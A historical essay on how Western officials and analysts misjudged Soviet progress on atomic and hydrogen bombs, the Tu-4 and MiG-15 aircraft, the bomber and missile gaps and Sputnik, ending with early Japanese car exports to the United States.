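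In a July 1948 memorandum, the CIA accepted that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make by 1955 but did not change its estimated date for the first one. A year later Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, wrote that the latest joint estimate was the first to draw on reliable intelligence, namely proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. He noted that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone. He had not heard even a rumour that they were making graphite pure enough to use instead, though he did not rule it out. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb used graphite.

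### What the Soviets copied

The Soviet Union copied the American plutonium bomb for its first atomic device. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet device followed that description closely. In this type of weapon, a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction.

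Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet design laboratory, acknowledged after the Cold War that his team had chosen a design that had already worked because the first test had to succeed. The team had its own ideas for a better bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) nonetheless reject the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Khariton had an obvious interest in the physicists' reputation, but they did still have a lot to do, even with a proven design.

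The Soviets had to find uranium, and by 1946 they were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. With the help of German specialists, they had to turn poor ore into pure metal. They then had to build a reactor to make plutonium from the metal and a chemical plant to extract it. They also had to make and test explosives that went off evenly around the plutonium core. They had to check the figures Klaus Fuchs had given them by their own experiments, since a stolen document may contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, reports that hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories were involved. In 1951 the Soviets tested a bomb of their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the first.

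Burr writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without it. The CIA's earliest date, mid-1950, would then have been about right, but its most probable date would still have been about two or three years too late. Ignorance of the spying therefore explains perhaps half of the CIA's error and very little of Groves's.

### Theft as an explanation

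Some officials did not at first believe the Soviets had exploded a bomb. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, thought a reactor might have blown up. A panel under Vannevar Bush examined the evidence and confirmed that it was a bomb.

On 17 October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, testified to the congressional committee on atomic energy. He argued that his agency had been wrong by only a few months, until the chairman read out the date it had called most probable. Hillenkoetter's claim was true only of the earliest date in the agency's estimate. Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets should "stumble on to the very best way to do this job" without help. Hillenkoetter mentioned the quality of Soviet science and warned against thinking the Russians "dumb". But Houghton found that none of the six explanations for the early bomb given at the hearing was the Soviet scientists'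 own ability.

In December the physicist Samuel Goudsmit complained to the *New York Times* that people assumed someone must have given the bomb away simply because Russia had it. He insisted that the Russians had built it by themselves, without captured Germans or American secrets. British police arrested Fuchs a few weeks later. Goudsmit was wrong about where the design came from, but he was right to warn against underestimating the people who built the bomb.

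After Fuchs confessed, people could correctly attribute the bomb's design to theft and keep their low opinion of Soviet science. York recalled that Americans still saw the Soviet Union as a basically backward country. In 1950 the House Un-American Activities Committee investigated wartime shipments of uranium compounds to the Soviet Union, another possible source of outside help with the bomb. CIA analysts, however, still did not believe in July 1950 that the Soviets had benefited from spying on the Manhattan Project.

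Some estimates also overcorrected. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic weapons on the north-western United States and return. According to Burr, the estimate had little basis in fact, because the Soviets did not begin producing bombs in quantity until 1953.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, with an atomic bomb supplying the heat and pressure. The United States first tested a large one on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its own fusion device nine months later, on 12 August 1953, and the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes American shock at the timing. The shock shows that Americans had expected the device later, but not how many years later. Bush's 1949 book had at least implied a long wait, since he expected a dictatorship to do badly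 at "involved and novel applications" of science.

The nine-month gap is misleading, however, because the two devices were very different. The American one had two stages, with an atomic bomb compressing a separate mass of fusion fuel, and released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviet one, conceived by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, had layers of fusion fuel and uranium wrapped around an atomic bomb. It released the energy of about 400,000 tons, mostly from splitting uranium, but unlike the American device it was small enough for a bomber to carry. *Research note*, an article drawing on declassified documents, reports that the Soviet device's yield was lower than people had thought. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, so the lag between comparable devices was three years.

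Fuchs could not have supplied the two-stage design, because he left Los Alamos in 1946 and Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller worked it out there in 1951. He did pass on earlier American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but they did not work. Some Western writers later suggested that Soviet scientists had deduced the design from the fallout of the 1952 test. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) reports a lecture in which Khariton and Smirnov rejected Western assertions about the hydrogen bomb. Khariton said that Soviet laboratories could not yet collect and analyse fallout well enough to learn anything from it.

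This account comes from interested parties, but the timing supports it. If Soviet scientists had worked out the design from the fallout in late 1952, they would hardly have waited until 1954 to begin serious work on it. They did know that the Americans had produced an explosion far larger than a layered device could, so they knew a better method existed. The layered bomb was a Soviet design, and the two-stage one probably was too. The Soviets had a description of the American atomic bomb and were four years behind in building one. They were three years behind with the two-stage hydrogen bomb, although they apparently had no description of the American design.

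## The Soviet Tu-4 bomber and the aircraft that followed it

On 18 October 1951 a Soviet crew dropped an atomic bomb from an aircraft for the first time, flying a Tu-4, a four-engined bomber that Soviet engineers had copied from the American B-29 Superfortress. In early 1945 the Soviet Union had about 15,000 operational warplanes but, by the estimates in Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an old and unreliable type. It had asked for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying wartime allies, but Washington had refused.

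### Taking a B-29 apart

On 29 July 1944 an American crew who had bombed Manchuria landed a B-29 called *Ramp Tramp* at Vladivostok. Two more B-29s landed there that November, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, later let them leave through Iran, and kept the aircraft.

On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to build an exact copy of the B-29 within two years, and cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already designing. Tupolev believed his own aircraft could fly further and carry more. But the Soviet bomber command did not expect a Soviet-designed heavy bomber in service before the early 1950s, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article by the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium.

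Tupolev's staff dismantled one B-29 in a Moscow hangar, kept another on the ground for reference and used a third, *Ramp Tramp*, for test flights. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. More than 900 factories and institutes then had to reproduce the parts. The historian Von Hardesty told CBS News in *Piece By Piece* that the engineers finished the design work in one year and produced aircraft in the next.

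Stalin wanted the B-29 copied exactly because changing one part would force changes to others, but Soviet factories could not do this. Much of the B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric sizes. Engineers therefore calculated how strong each part had to be and chose slightly thicker or thinner sheet, from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres. The finished aircraft weighed about 1 per cent more than a B-29. Chemists also had to identify the materials in the American parts, and had particular trouble with the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

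Tupolev did not copy the B-29's engine. Soviet factories had built engines from the American firm Wright under licence for years, and the designer Arkady Shvetsov had developed them into one slightly more powerful than the B-29's. At first the Soviet engine overheated, and its propellers often failed. Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev Museum, later said that the Soviet engines caught fire as the American ones did.

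The B-29's gunners sat at sighting stations and aimed guns in distant turrets through analogue computers. A team under I. I. Toropov reproduced this system, which Western observers had thought was beyond Soviet industry. But Soviet factories could not make the bomber's large tyres, so the government sent agents abroad to buy some on the war surplus market.

Tupolev's engineers reproduced even a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the cabin paint. Western stories later made this copying sound mindless, but Leonid Kerber, who worked beside Tupolev, explained that they copied such details so that the secret police could not accuse them of disobeying Stalin. Tupolev had already been imprisoned for several years on an absurd charge of helping the Nazis.

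The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about 25 months from its prototype contract to the B-29's first flight in September 1942, so copying was hardly faster, although Tupolev's first aircraft came off a production line rather than being a prototype like Boeing's. The Tu-4 first flew 56 months after the B-29, and about 33 of those months passed before the copying began. The Tu-4 became fully operational in 1948 and 1949, and Soviet factories built about 850.

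### The air show at Tushino

On 3 August 1947 foreign attachés at the Tushino airfield in Moscow watched three large bombers fly past at 600 feet. They reasonably assumed that these were the three interned B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, which convinced them that Soviet factories were building their own. The three bombers were in fact new Tu-4s, but the Tu-70 had the wings and tail of the dismantled B-29.

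A German newspaper had reported in November 1946, before the show, that the Soviets were copying the B-29. According to Ingenium, most aviation experts rejected the story because they thought Soviet industry was too backward to build such a copy. Many were speechless when they heard that the Soviet government had tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes that year. Their doubt resembled General Groves's view that the Soviets could not build an atomic bomb even from complete blueprints. But Ingenium names none of these experts, and there is little evidence that Western intelligence agencies formally made the same mistake.

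Farquhar's *A Need to Know* reports that in 1946 the planners of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called Soviet strategic air forces "ineffective". They were right, since those forces had only a few dozen old bombers. The planners were preparing for a war in which the United States would start fighting on 1 January 1948, when the Tu-4 was barely entering service. They also admitted that they knew too little about the Soviet Union to choose specific targets for American bombers.

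One official study rated Soviet aircraft designers much more highly than the aviation experts did. The physicist William Shockley, later a co-inventor of the transistor, wrote the study, *Relative Technological Achievements in Weapon Characteristics in USSR and USA*, for the War Department in January 1946. He plotted the performance of each country's weapons by date and measured the lag between the two countries. He put Soviet aircraft one to three years behind and wrote that the lag in such technologies would not exceed three years. He noted that Soviet engineers had raised engine power from 1,500 to 2,200 horsepower in two years, while the Americans had needed four and a half. The first Soviet engines were modified foreign designs, but he considered the more powerful ones original.

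Shockley overestimated Soviet progress on heavy bombers. The B-29 went into combat in June 1944, and the Tu-4 was ready for service four to five years later. The Soviet Union had spent the war building fighters and ground-attack aircraft and had hardly tried to build heavy bombers, so his trend lines were a poor guide to them.

After Tushino, some Western estimates were much too high. In 1949 a British specialist, Wing Commander Lee, said that the Russians were making 75 to 100 of the new bombers a month with the help of imported German workers, according to Papers Past's *British Specialist Assesses Strength of Red Air Force*. The true average was below 20 a month. German help is a poor explanation for the copying, because the Soviet authorities deported most of their German aviation specialists to the Soviet Union in October 1946, when Tupolev's team already had a full-scale mock-up.

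In a more measured post-war paper, now in the History Commons collection, official British analysts counted 7,000 to 8,000 skilled Germans in the Soviet aircraft industry and judged that the industry could easily build a moderate-sized strategic air force.

The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way mission. Even so, the United States deployed Nike anti-aircraft missiles and radar-guided guns in response to the Tu-4 and the jets that followed it.

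### From copies to original designs

Walter Boyne, a former director of the US National Air and Space Museum, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Tu-4 project modernised the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers. Hardesty, writing in Smithsonian magazine, also credits it with modernising the industry but says Soviet technology remained inferior. Sergei Korolev later ran the Soviet space programme with a system Tupolev had devised, in which a named senior official in each ministry was held responsible for late parts.

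Neither historian can show what the industry would have learned if Stalin had let Tupolev build his own bomber. But Tupolev's later aircraft show that the copying did not stop his bureau from designing. It first enlarged the Tu-4. The Tu-85, which flew in January 1951, was over 50 per cent heavier than the Tu-4 and had nearly twice the range. The Soviet government cancelled it in favour of the faster Tu-95, which had a fuselage as wide as the B-29's but new swept wings and turboprop engines (jet engines that turn propellers). The smaller Tu-16, a twin-engined jet, entered service in 1954, and one dropped the first Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955.

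The Tu-95 first flew in November 1952, seven months after its nearest American equivalent, the B-52. It entered service in 1956, about a year after the B-52. These dates understate the Soviet lag, because the B-52 was a pure jet and considerably faster. Still, measured by first flights, the lag in heavy bombers fell from 56 months to seven in a little over five years, after Tupolev's bureau had stopped copying.

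The MiG-15 fighter had a copied engine in a Soviet airframe. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell its Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines of the time, to the Soviet Union. Vladimir Klimov's bureau copied it and then developed a stronger version. The designers Artem Mikoyan and Mikhail Gurevich built a small fighter around the engine, with wings swept back to reduce drag near the speed of sound. They drew on German wartime research into swept wings, as did the designers of the American F-86 Sabre. The MiG-15 first flew on 30 December 1947, three months after the Sabre.

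Soviet pilots began flying MiG-15s over Korea in November 1950, surprising the Americans. The MiG easily outran the F-80, the main American jet there, and the US Air Force sent Sabres in December. The MiG climbed faster and flew higher than the early Sabres, while the Sabre dived better and had a better gunsight.

The British engine does not explain why the MiG was so good. Pratt & Whitney built the Nene under licence, and the US Navy flew it in the Panther, a straight-winged fighter that was slower than the MiG. Someone who knew only that both engines came from a Rolls-Royce design could not have predicted which aircraft would be faster.

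While American pilots were still fighting MiGs, an article in a journal of the US Air Force's Air University (1952) traced Soviet military aviation back to foreign engineers. The German manufacturer Junkers had built a modern bomber plant near Moscow in the early 1920s, and many of the first Soviet fighter squadrons flew Heinkel designs. This history was accurate but thirty years out of date. Boyne points out that the Soviet Union led the world in building and operating large bombers in the 1930s, before anyone there had seen a B-29.

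The MiG also hastened the end of the Tu-4. MiGs shot down American B-29s over Korea, which confirmed to the Soviets that their copy of the B-29 was obsolete.

### The bomber gap

By the mid-1950s many Americans feared a "bomber gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. The fear concerned two aircraft, the Tu-95 and the four-engined M-4 jet, which the West called the Bear and the Bison. Crowds in Moscow had seen the Bison in 1954. According to a widely repeated story, ten Bisons flew past at the 1955 air show, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28. In May 1956 a *U.S. News & World Report* headline asked whether the Soviets could take the lead in the air.

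The official forecast appeared in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956), a National Intelligence Estimate, which is a formal joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. According to the estimate, the Soviet Union had only a small number of heavy bombers in operation but could launch about 630 at the United States from its home bases by mid-1959. The total force would have had to be larger, since some aircraft are always under repair. In fact the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in 1959.

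| Who and when | What the judgement rested on | Prediction or claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shockley, January 1946 | Trends in weapon performance | Soviet aircraft at most 3 years behind | Tu-4 ready 4 to 5 years after the B-29 | Overestimate, 1 to 2 years |
| US war planners, 1946 | Existing Soviet forces | Strategic air forces ineffective | A few dozen old bombers until the Tu-4 entered service | None |
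| Aviation experts, late 1946 | Belief that Soviet industry was too backward | The Soviets are not copying the B-29 | Tu-4 flew within 6 months | Underestimate, no date given |
| US intelligence agencies, March 1956 | Fragmentary evidence, assumed Soviet needs | About 630 heavy bombers ready to launch in mid-1959 | Fewer than 200 in service | Overestimate, more than 430 bombers |

The analysts explained in a foreword that they had based their figures only partly on evidence about current Soviet forces, which was incomplete and could not by itself support a forecast three years ahead. They also relied on their own view of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They assumed that those leaders would feel bound to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces, would have to depend mainly on aircraft for such attacks, and would therefore put substantial effort into long-range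 bombers. This looks like mirror imaging, because the United States was relying on such a bomber force itself, although the analysts also cited current evidence for their assumptions.

They did warn that they could not be confident in the result, partly because the Soviet Union might decide to concentrate on missiles, which it largely did. The first Bisons also lacked the range to attack the United States and return, so there was little reason to build hundreds of them. The Soviet Union did build about 1,500 of the medium-range Tu-16, which suited targets in Europe and Asia. A 1963 National Intelligence Estimate, published by the U.S. State Department, describes Soviet strategic forces as heavily influenced by a concentration on Europe and Asia.

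Analysts may also have erred on the high side because they thought it safer. *The Need to Know*, a 1963 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes some major American policies of the previous ten years as "safety-first measures" based on inadequate information.

The bomber gap followed a series of surprises: the Tu-4 in 1947, the atomic bomb in 1949, the MiG-15 in 1950 and the fusion device in 1953. These surprises probably made the overestimate easier to believe, but the reasons analysts gave in 1956 were assumptions about Soviet strategy, which they would have needed whatever had happened at Tushino.

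The American U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and its photographs indicated that the Soviets probably had far fewer advanced bombers than Americans had feared, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. US intelligence agencies lowered their bomber forecasts over the next few years, while public alarm shifted to a supposed missile gap.

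## Sputnik and Soviet rockets, 1946 to 1961

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, an aluminium sphere 22 inches across that weighed about 180 pounds and sent out a radio beep. Soviet engineers had designed the rocket that launched it, the R-7, to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. Because no American satellite existed yet, nobody could explain Sputnik as a copy of one, and many Americans credited captured Germans instead.

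American intelligence analysts had been forecasting a Soviet satellite for almost two years before Sputnik was launched, and President Eisenhower had their forecasts. The launch surprised the newspapers and most of Congress, and it has a reputation for having surprised everyone in the United States.

### What analysts expected

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings through declassified papers. It appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency had a reputation to defend, but it quotes the papers at length. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, wrote that launching a small satellite within three years was almost certainly feasible and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of doing so. In December 1955 the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958.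 A month later the CIA's scientific analysts thought a launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviets spared no effort, which proved too early.

The joint estimate of December 1955 came before the Soviet government had approved a satellite. According to Nebraska Studies, the designers Sergei Korolev and Mikhail Tikhonravov asked in May 1954 for permission to launch one, and the government gave it on 30 January 1956. It wanted a heavy scientific satellite in 1957, but that project fell behind schedule, and Korolev launched the much simpler Sputnik first.

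In March 1957 the agencies issued a new estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*. They wrote that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be the first country to do so.

Analysts had more trouble predicting the launch date. In April they saw signs of an approaching launch but could not tell whether the Soviets meant to test a long-range missile or orbit a satellite. In July the CIA received a report that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague "we will launch it this September or October". On 30 September, four days before the satellite went up, another Soviet scientist said in Washington that it was still undergoing tests.

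Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, later recalled urging a Colonel White, who headed the agency's missile analysts, to circulate her information on the coming Sputnik launch. He refused because it came from the Soviets and he did not believe anything they said. She bet him a case of champagne that the launch would happen. Page remembered having the likely launch dates by May, but the earliest report of them that Ryan and Keeley could find is from July.

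Ryan and Keeley call Sputnik a success for American intelligence, but the National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified documents, counts both Sputnik and the first tests of an intercontinental missile among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. The documents support Ryan and Keeley on the satellite and the National Security Archive on the missile. In March 1957 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets were probably developing an intercontinental missile but had no direct evidence of it. The Soviets announced a successful test on 26 August, and when a congressional committee asked about it, the CIA's deputy director could not confirm or deny it.

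The analysts had been a little lucky even on the satellite. In a 1958 review of their estimates, CIA staff admitted saying that the Soviets *could* orbit a satellite in 1957 but not predicting that they would.

### The president, the press and Congress

The United States could probably have launched the first satellite. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration turned down an Army proposal that used an existing rocket and chose the Navy's Vanguard, which needed new rocket stages and would take about a year longer. Vanguard would carry better instruments and kept the satellite apart from secret missile work. Eisenhower also wanted a scientific satellite to establish that one country's spacecraft could pass over another, a precedent that would later help American spy satellites.

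Eisenhower's advisers had warned him about prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, one of his assistants, wrote in May 1955 that the stakes made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower did not see it as a race, and at a press conference on 9 October 1957 he said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Photographs from the U-2 spy plane had persuaded him that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles, but he did not mention the photographs. He had judged Soviet rocketry about right but misjudged how Americans would react.

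The press did not believe him. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had long argued that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, demanded a special session of Congress. Senator Lyndon Johnson joked that the better American satellite might have chrome trim and automatic windscreen wipers. Representative William Minshall, from Eisenhower's own party, accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". The CIA had told a few senior members of Congress about the Soviet satellite work, but almost certainly not Minshall.

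Ryan and Keeley write that Americans panicked, but most of their evidence comes from newspapers and politicians, so it shows the mood of editors and senators better than that of the public. Commentators still call such alarms "Sputnik moments", and RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025) reports that some applied the phrase to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

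### The captured Germans

At the same press conference Eisenhower told reporters that the Russians had captured all the German scientists at Peenemünde, where Germany had developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. But Wernher von Braun and the leading members of his team had surrendered to the Americans. The idea later became a joke in the thriller *Ice Station Zebra*. In a line quoted by the blog WeaponsMan, German scientists have made the British camera, the American film and the Soviet satellite that carries them.

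The story was partly true. The victorious Allies all wanted German experts for their own programmes, as Mick describes in *Serving Two Dictators*. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of studies and documents on Soviet missiles, reports that the Soviet Union took about 400 German scientists and technicians for its missile work, along with V-2s and the tools to make them. The first Soviet ballistic missile, the R-1, was a copy of the V-2.

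In the Soviet Union, the Germans rebuilt V-2s, which the Soviets began test-firing in 1947, and raised the engine's thrust from 25 to 35 tons. In December 1948 they finished a study for the R-10, an improved V-2 with a range of 430 nautical miles. The following spring they began designing the R-14, a cone-shaped missile meant to carry a 6,600-pound warhead 1,600 nautical miles using a single engine with 100 tons of thrust. Meanwhile, a Soviet team worked separately to extend the V-2's range.

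Many of the Germans worked at a branch institute near Ostashkov, far from the main design bureau outside Moscow. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, describes their isolation in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000). Soviet engineers collected the Germans' reports and questioned them, but told them little about the work of Korolev's bureau and never built the missiles the Germans designed. In *Russians in Germany* (2004), Siddiqi places the more important transfer earlier, in 1945 and 1946, when Korolev and other Soviet engineers went to Germany to reconstruct the V-2 and learned to work together.

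German specialists did contribute to Soviet missile guidance. A group in Moscow helped develop a new stabilising system, probably for a ballistic missile, and the Soviets had made about 40 complete sets by 1954. Other Germans worked on guidance for anti-aircraft missiles, and their later descriptions matched the system the Soviets built around Moscow.

The Soviets sent most of the German missile specialists home in the early 1950s, and Western interrogators questioned them. American analysts learned a great deal about Soviet institutes, engines and designs this way, but the information was old. In their 1957 survey of Soviet organisations, the analysts repeatedly noted that they had no information from after 1949 or 1950, and they had none on any German work after 1954. They also could not find out what the Soviets had done with the German studies. Western observers had similarly lost track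 of Japanese aircraft in the 1930s, when Japan stopped needing foreign suppliers.

The CIA and the other agencies thought that a Soviet programme had advanced rapidly since about 1948 and could produce advanced missiles of every type the Soviet Union needed. They did not conclude that Soviet missiles depended on Germans, but the German reports still misled them about what a Soviet intercontinental missile would look like. They guessed at its design by combining engines the Germans had told them about, two of 100 tons' thrust in the first stage and one of 35 tons in the second. Their hypothetical missile weighed 300,000 pounds and carried a 1,500-pound warhead.

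The R-7 weighed about 500,000 pounds, had more than twice the thrust of the imaginary missile's first stage and could carry a 6,000-pound warhead.

### Why the R-7 was so large

The Soviet government approved the R-7 in May 1954, after most of the German missile specialists had left. The rocket had to be powerful because early Soviet hydrogen bombs were heavy. Siddiqi reports that its designers had to enlarge it after the bomb designers, including Andrei Sakharov, asked for a much heavier warhead than Korolev had planned.

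Engineers usually stack the stages of a large rocket and light the upper ones in flight. Nobody then had much experience starting an engine at high altitude, so Korolev's bureau put four boosters around a central core and lit all five on the ground. The boosters dropped away when they ran out of fuel, and the core flew on. Tikhonravov had been studying such clusters since the late 1940s.

The engines also departed from the German designs. The Soviet engine designer Valentin Glushko had tried to build a very large engine with one combustion chamber, but it burned unstably. For the R-7 he gave each engine four smaller chambers and one shared set of pumps. As late as August 1959, a panel advising the CIA had the R-7's weight right but could not decide how its stages fitted together.

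Some Western writers have pointed out that the R-7's boosters were cone-shaped, like the German R-14. Soviet designers may have taken the shape from the R-14, but that rocket had one engine and one stage, so the German designers had not solved the problems that made an intercontinental rocket difficult.

German help also doesn't explain the Soviet lead well, because the Americans had von Braun. His group worked on the Army rocket that Eisenhower's administration had passed over in 1955. A version of that rocket launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

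Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could build very powerful engines and put a great deal of effort into one project, but it was weak evidence about the rest of Soviet technology. Vanguard had a smaller rocket but more advanced instruments, and the March 1957 estimate had identified electronics as a Soviet weakness that would limit missile production until about 1958. The Soviet rocket was large partly because Soviet warheads were heavy, and a country with lighter bombs could use a smaller missile.

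### The missile gap

In November 1957 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 in 1961. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird, argues that the Air Force took its figure of 500 missiles from its bomber forecasts. Its analysts had assumed that the Soviets would want to destroy a certain list of American targets and would need about 500 bombers to do it. When the bomber gap turned out to be imaginary, they applied the same number to missiles. The number matches a 1956 intelligence estimate that, by Kaplan's account, said the Soviets could have 500 bombers within four or five years. He found no solid evidence for the missile figure.

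Soviet leaders encouraged the error. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Two years earlier, their colleague Colonel White had ignored true Soviet statements about Sputnik.

The agencies agreed on large numbers at first, but argued about them from 1959. The August 1960 figures below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The other figures come from Bird and Bird, including the actual numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s.

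| Forecast | Forecaster | Soviet launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
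| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| | **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

The Air Force, which wanted many missiles and bombers of its own, gave the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Their forecasts were closer to the truth, though still far too high. But they had a motive for low numbers just as the Air Force had one for high numbers, so their greater accuracy is weak evidence that they analysed the problem better.

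All of them assumed that the R-7 would be widely deployed, since the Soviets kept testing it. The R-7 was a good space rocket but a bad weapon, because it burned liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in the tanks for long, and each launch site was enormous. The Soviets built only a few launchers and waited for a smaller missile that could stay fueled. In October 1960 a prototype of that missile exploded at the test range, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. Test launches there stopped for three months.

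Some evidence had suggested that the Soviet missile programme was small. A panel of experts expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but only 15 had taken place by August. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that deploying 500 missiles could take up to 500,000 construction workers, yet they found no launch sites outside the test range. They could not rule them out, because U-2 flights had photographed only part of the country and ended after the Soviets shot down one of the planes on 1 May 1960.

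The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. By the following summer, satellites had covered many of the places where analysts suspected missiles, and most had none. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September, over the Air Force's dissent, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and correctly forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963.

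| Who and when | What the judgement rested on | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, March 1957 | Soviet missile work and public statements | Soviets able to orbit a satellite in 1957 | Sputnik, October 1957 | None |
| The same | German reports, American experience | Intercontinental missile in service in 1960–61 | 4 launchers by mid-1960 | None |
| The same | The same | 1,500-pound warhead | 6,000-pound warhead | Underestimate, 4,500 pounds |
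| US agencies, November 1957 | Assumed Soviet aims | 500 missiles by the end of 1962 | 91 launchers in mid-1963 | Overestimate, about 400 |

The belief in a missile gap was an overcorrection by the public and politicians, who had underestimated Soviet rockets before Sputnik and overestimated them afterwards. Intelligence analysts had not underestimated the Soviets beforehand, at least about the satellite, but they also overestimated Soviet missiles afterwards. Soon after Sputnik, experts reviewing the CIA's work told its director that the United States was two to three years behind in ballistic missiles. The United States deployed its first intercontinental missiles in 1959 and had more of them than the Soviet Union by 1961 at the latest.

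The agencies were much more accurate about the shorter-range missiles that the Soviets aimed at Europe and Asia. In June 1961 they estimated 250 to 300 launchers, and the satellite photographs supported that figure in September. As with bombers, the Soviet Union had built a large force to hit its neighbours and a small one to hit the United States.

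## Japanese cars, chips and computers, 1950 to 1992

In September 1954 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, told the National Security Council that in recent talks in Tokyo he had told the Japanese premier not to expect a big American market because the Japanese "don't make the things we want", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 214th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954). By 1965 Japan was selling more to the United States than it was buying from it.

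Dulles was trying to help Japan. He feared that the country, cut off from its old markets in China, might drift towards the communists, and he thought it would have to sell its goods in South-East Asia. The State Department's *Minutes of Cabinet Meeting* show him telling the Cabinet that summer that Japanese products had little future in the United States. At the same meeting the Treasury Secretary, George Humphrey, complained that Japanese electrical equipment was disrupting American industry, which suggests that Americans wanted it. A U.S. policy paper from the early Cold War, published by the State Department, forecast that Japan would need outside help "for the foreseeable future", however much its trade improved.

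These officials were judging what Japan then sold and did not mention copying, but ordinary Americans did. According to *The New 'Made in Japan'*, a paper on Japanese car makers, people had often derided Japanese goods as poor imitations of European or American ones and joked about them.

### The first Toyotas in America

In 1958 the joke was fair about one Japanese product, the Toyota Crown. On highways its engine would suddenly become loud and lose power. Toyota admits in its company history that it knew this before it began exporting the car to the United States. It relied instead on the Crown's reputation in Japan and a successful drive from London to Tokyo. It had not looked into American car laws either, and the first 30 cars were shipped without headlights because the Japanese lamps did not meet California's standard.

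Toyota had sold 287 Crowns in the United States by the end of 1958, at $1,999 each, according to its *Toyopet Crown*. The cars vibrated badly at high speed, and parts broke. Toyota's *Passenger car exports suspended* puts the American subsidiary's accumulated losses at more than $1.42 million by the end of 1960, when Toyota stopped sending the Crown. The subsidiary relied on sales of the Land Cruiser, an off-road vehicle, until it had a car that suited the market.

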